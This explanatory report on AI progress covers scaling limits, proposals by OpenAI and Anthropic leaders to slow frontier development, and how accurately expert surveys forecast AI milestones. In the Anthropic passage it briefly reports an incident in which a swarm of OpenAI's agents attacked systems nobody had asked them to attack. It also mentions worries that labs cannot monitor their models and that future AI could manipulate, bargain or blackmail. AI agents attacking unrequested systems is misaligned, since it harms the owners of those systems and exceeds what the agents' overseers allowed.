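Five days after METR's assessment, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published a less optimistic view. Every five years AI100 asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of 12, according to Constantin.

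The panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, which means using ever more compute and data. It argues that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. Data centres are also straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Investment has surpassed earlier booms, but the panel finds no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way".

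OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the three years before, so a lack of data had not yet stopped pretraining from improving. Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that used less compute than outsiders thought, and METR found no data shortage likely to stop progress within a year. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time to drive the next phase. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have been the main driver of progress for years, so the limits of scaling need not lead to a plateau.

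The panel's economic argument is harder to answer. Better methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but the companies are spending the savings on more ambitious models and larger data centres. If AI doesn't earn enough to cover that spending, investors will eventually stop paying for it. Efficiency gains would then slow as well, because research also needs compute. This is more likely to happen over several years than within METR's 12 months.

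### Slowing down by choice

Progress could also slow if developers decide to hold back. In September 2026, the heads of research or management at two leading companies argued that they should.

OpenAI's chief scientist expects the systems of the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones and to increasingly drive their own development (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he thinks no company can control and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. According to The Tribune's *'No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise'*, OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling if necessary, but he also wants international coordination.

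Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI's growing role in building its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety research. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

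In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

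The effect depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training about six weeks apart. If each had to exist before work on the next could start, the waits would have these effects:

| Wait after each model | Time from one model to the next | Reduction in pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 days | – |
| 14 days | 56 days | 25% |
| 60 days | 102 days | 59% |
| 90 days | 132 days | 68% |

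These are upper limits, because a company can keep doing research with its older models during the wait. A 25% cut would still leave Anthropic at about 1.5 times its pace before October 2025, so its current rule would fall far short of cancelling the acceleration that METR measured.

Voluntary limits also bind only the companies that accept them. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September essay. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Other critics want to go further, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

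A chosen slowdown would look the same as a forced one on a chart of released models, but the inputs would differ. Developers who run into a limit spend as much as before, or more, and gain less. If they choose to slow down, they delay training runs or use less compute, and progress can resume as soon as they change their minds. A company could also keep improving its models without releasing them, in which case the chart would level off while capability kept rising. Distinguishing these cases requires internal scores, compute records and training dates. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since October 2026, and Altman has promised independent evaluators similar access at OpenAI.

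## What experts predicted and what happened

AI researchers predicted when machines would gain several of the skills described above. In 2016, they expected robots to fold laundry as well as shop staff do by about 2022 and to beat the best runners in a street race in about 2028. Robots were fast enough for the race by April 2026, but they still often fail to fold a towel. The researchers' predicted dates for the hardest mathematics problems were more than 20 years too late.

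The dates come from three surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated most of the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with 738 researchers, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with 2,778 researchers from a wider range of conferences. Response rates ranged from 15% to 21%.

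### Four questions

The surveys asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Four of the tasks involve skills covered in earlier sections:

- *Go.* Defeat the best players, "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played".
- *Speech.* Transcribe speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as a typical person can.
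- *Running.* "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" with a two-legged robot.
- *Laundry.* Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

A successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible under this definition, but a task can also be feasible before anyone has done it.

### How the surveys turn answers into dates

Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability for a task. Half of them named the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

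F(t) = (1/n) · Σ Fᵢ(t)

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the task being feasible by time t, and n is the number of people. The survey's median date is the time at which F reaches 50%.

The date when the averaged curve reaches 50% can differ from the date the middle respondent would choose. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a task being feasible by 2030 at 80%, 50% and 5%. The middle researcher's 50% date is 2030, but the average chance for that year is 45%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later.

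In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys using what appear to be the median answers to the direct question about a 50% chance. The table shows these answers beside the dates from the averaged 2016 curves.

| Task | 2016 survey, averaged curve | 2016 survey, middle answer | 2022 survey, middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go with human-sized training | about 2034 | 2024–25 | 2032 |
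| Accented speech in noise | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 |
| 5 km street race | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Folding laundry | about 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 |

The two methods give dates for Go that are more than nine years apart, even though both use the same survey. Only 42 people answered the Go question in 2016, and 28 to 33 answered each of the other three, so a few unusual answers could also have shifted the results.

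Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2016, respondents asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song typically said ten years ahead, while those asked for the chance of this happening within ten years typically said 27.5%, according to Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so the surveys weight them equally.

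### Checking the conditions

No program has been shown to meet the 2016 survey's condition for Go. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the survey began, so the question was about how efficiently a program learns. Respondents read that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in Lee's lifetime. To meet the condition, a program would have to learn from a 2,000th as many games as AlphaGo did. KataGo and later versions of AlphaGo are stronger than the version that beat Lee, but they too learned from far more games than any person could play.

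The speech task has been partly shown to be feasible. Alexander counts it as achieved in 2022, but his short description leaves out the noisy environment. Whisper has matched or beaten people in several kinds of noise. With English spoken as a second language, which is closer to the survey's condition, it did so only when the noise was fairly low. Newer systems make fewer errors, and the standard is a typical person rather than a professional transcriber, so the task is probably feasible for English by now. The evidence is much weaker for languages with little training audio.

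*Running.* The autonomous robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged 25.1 km/h, fast enough to finish 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes. The best human runners need more than 12 and a half. Strictly, the robot did not meet the condition, because it ran a different distance on a prepared course and did not race the fastest people. But it could presumably keep up the same speed for 5 kilometres, having done so for 21, and organisers of human road races close the streets too. If a closed course counts, the task was feasible by April 2026, about two years before the averaged date from 2016 and six years before the middle answer from 2022. If "city streets" means streets with ordinary traffic and pedestrians, no robot has come close to showing that it can do the task.

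No robot has been shown to match a shop employee at folding laundry. Figure's robots failed in 44% of their attempts at chores in unfamiliar homes. Galbot's robot folded clothes without help at the 2026 Robot Games, but the judges did not compare it with a shop employee. The 2016 forecast was therefore at least four years too early, unless some lab could have met the standard and didn't try. The 2022 forecast of 2027 may still turn out to be right.

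### How far the dates moved

In both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median prediction was that the street race was ten years away and laundry about five years away. Across all 32 tasks, the typical predicted date was three years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey.

Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current date: about three for an easy task, five to ten for a moderately hard one, and about 50 for a very hard one. If so, the expected date moves a year later with each year that passes, until the task is suddenly done.

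The predicted dates became earlier after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that the dates predicted for the same 32 tasks were on average one year earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. Among respondents who named dates for fixed probabilities, the date for the street race became about 3.5 years earlier and the date for speech 2.7 years earlier. The changes for Go (1.6 years) and laundry (0.7) were too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents gave all four tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033, and expected speech first, then laundry, the race and Go.

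The change over one year did not reverse the earlier shift toward later dates. Of the 18 tasks that the journal version compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones.

### Which forecasts were too early and which too late

Levermore checked the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 and found no overall lean in either direction. The researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.19. This is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

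Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. When Levermore multiplied or divided all the waiting times by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened it to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. But text and code had progressed faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

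The 2022 forecasts placed tasks involving text too far in the future. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided it could do five of the tasks, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away. Respondents also expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Pluribus had beaten professionals in 2019, so some of the error came from not knowing what AI could already do.

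The experts' largest error was in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) lists the tasks that respondents in 2023 considered hardest. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27, or by 2050. OpenAI's agents have since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, about 24 years before that date. The survey allowed no further human input once the system had a list of problems, so whether the result strictly meets that condition depends on how much OpenAI's staff guided the agents.

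The errors do not divide neatly into mental and physical tasks, since robots reached the speed for the street race earlier than predicted but are behind the forecast for laundry. A program can easily practise mathematics and running with reliable automatic scoring, but not laundry. Researchers seem to have judged difficulty partly by how hard a task is for people, which led them to expect mathematics too late and laundry too soon.

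Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. Forecasters knew the current scores, and a year left little time for surprises, so their accuracy doesn't show that they could predict decades ahead when AI will be able to do a task.

### Human-level ability as a whole

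Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how the term is defined. Grace's surveys use two definitions. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. Full automation of labour means that they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions include physical work and concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

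| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Since occupations consist of tasks, the predicted dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close together, but in the 2023 survey they were 69 years apart. Grace and her colleagues can't explain the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded respondents of the obstacles to automation.

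The form of the question also changed the answer. In 2023, people asked to name the year by which there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave an average of 17 years. People asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied an average of 34 years. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia expected such machines in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America.

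Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations and took the median probability for each year instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048.

Other forecasts set a lower bar or ask something different:

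- *Almost every task.* *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey in late 2019, defines human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do every or almost every task that people can do now. Respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2060. Allowing "almost every" task should bring the date forward, since a few stubborn physical tasks would no longer delay it.
- *A set of tests.* The forecasting website Metaculus has two popular questions on general AI. By Alexander's account, the harder one requires a system to answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set, pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's) and explain its choices. A system could do all that and still be unable to wire a house.
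- *Other experts' opinions.* In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts which of several scenarios their fellow panellists would say best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average expert expected 23% of them to choose "rapid" progress, as a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains. The institute changed its report after critics pointed out that this is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

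Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the gap to human level their own field had closed since they joined it. If each field continued at the same rate, the typical one would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. The fields will probably get there sooner, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said it had been slower. But a field such as speech recognition or computer vision could reach human level long before machines can do every task.

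The researchers attributed past progress to more than computing power. In 2022, AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if each of several inputs had grown or improved only half as much. For computing, the question was about a smaller fall in hardware costs.

| Input | Progress lost, median answer |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computing hardware | 60% |
| Work on training data | 50% |
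| Better algorithms | 50% |
| Funding | 35% |
| Researchers' effort | 25% |

If the five inputs worked separately, halving all of them would remove half of the progress, so the answers should add up to about 50%, but they add up to 220%. Some overlap is reasonable, since funding pays for both researchers and computers, but the total also suggests that many people were guessing. The answers are therefore better evidence that researchers thought several inputs mattered than of how much progress would continue if one ran short.
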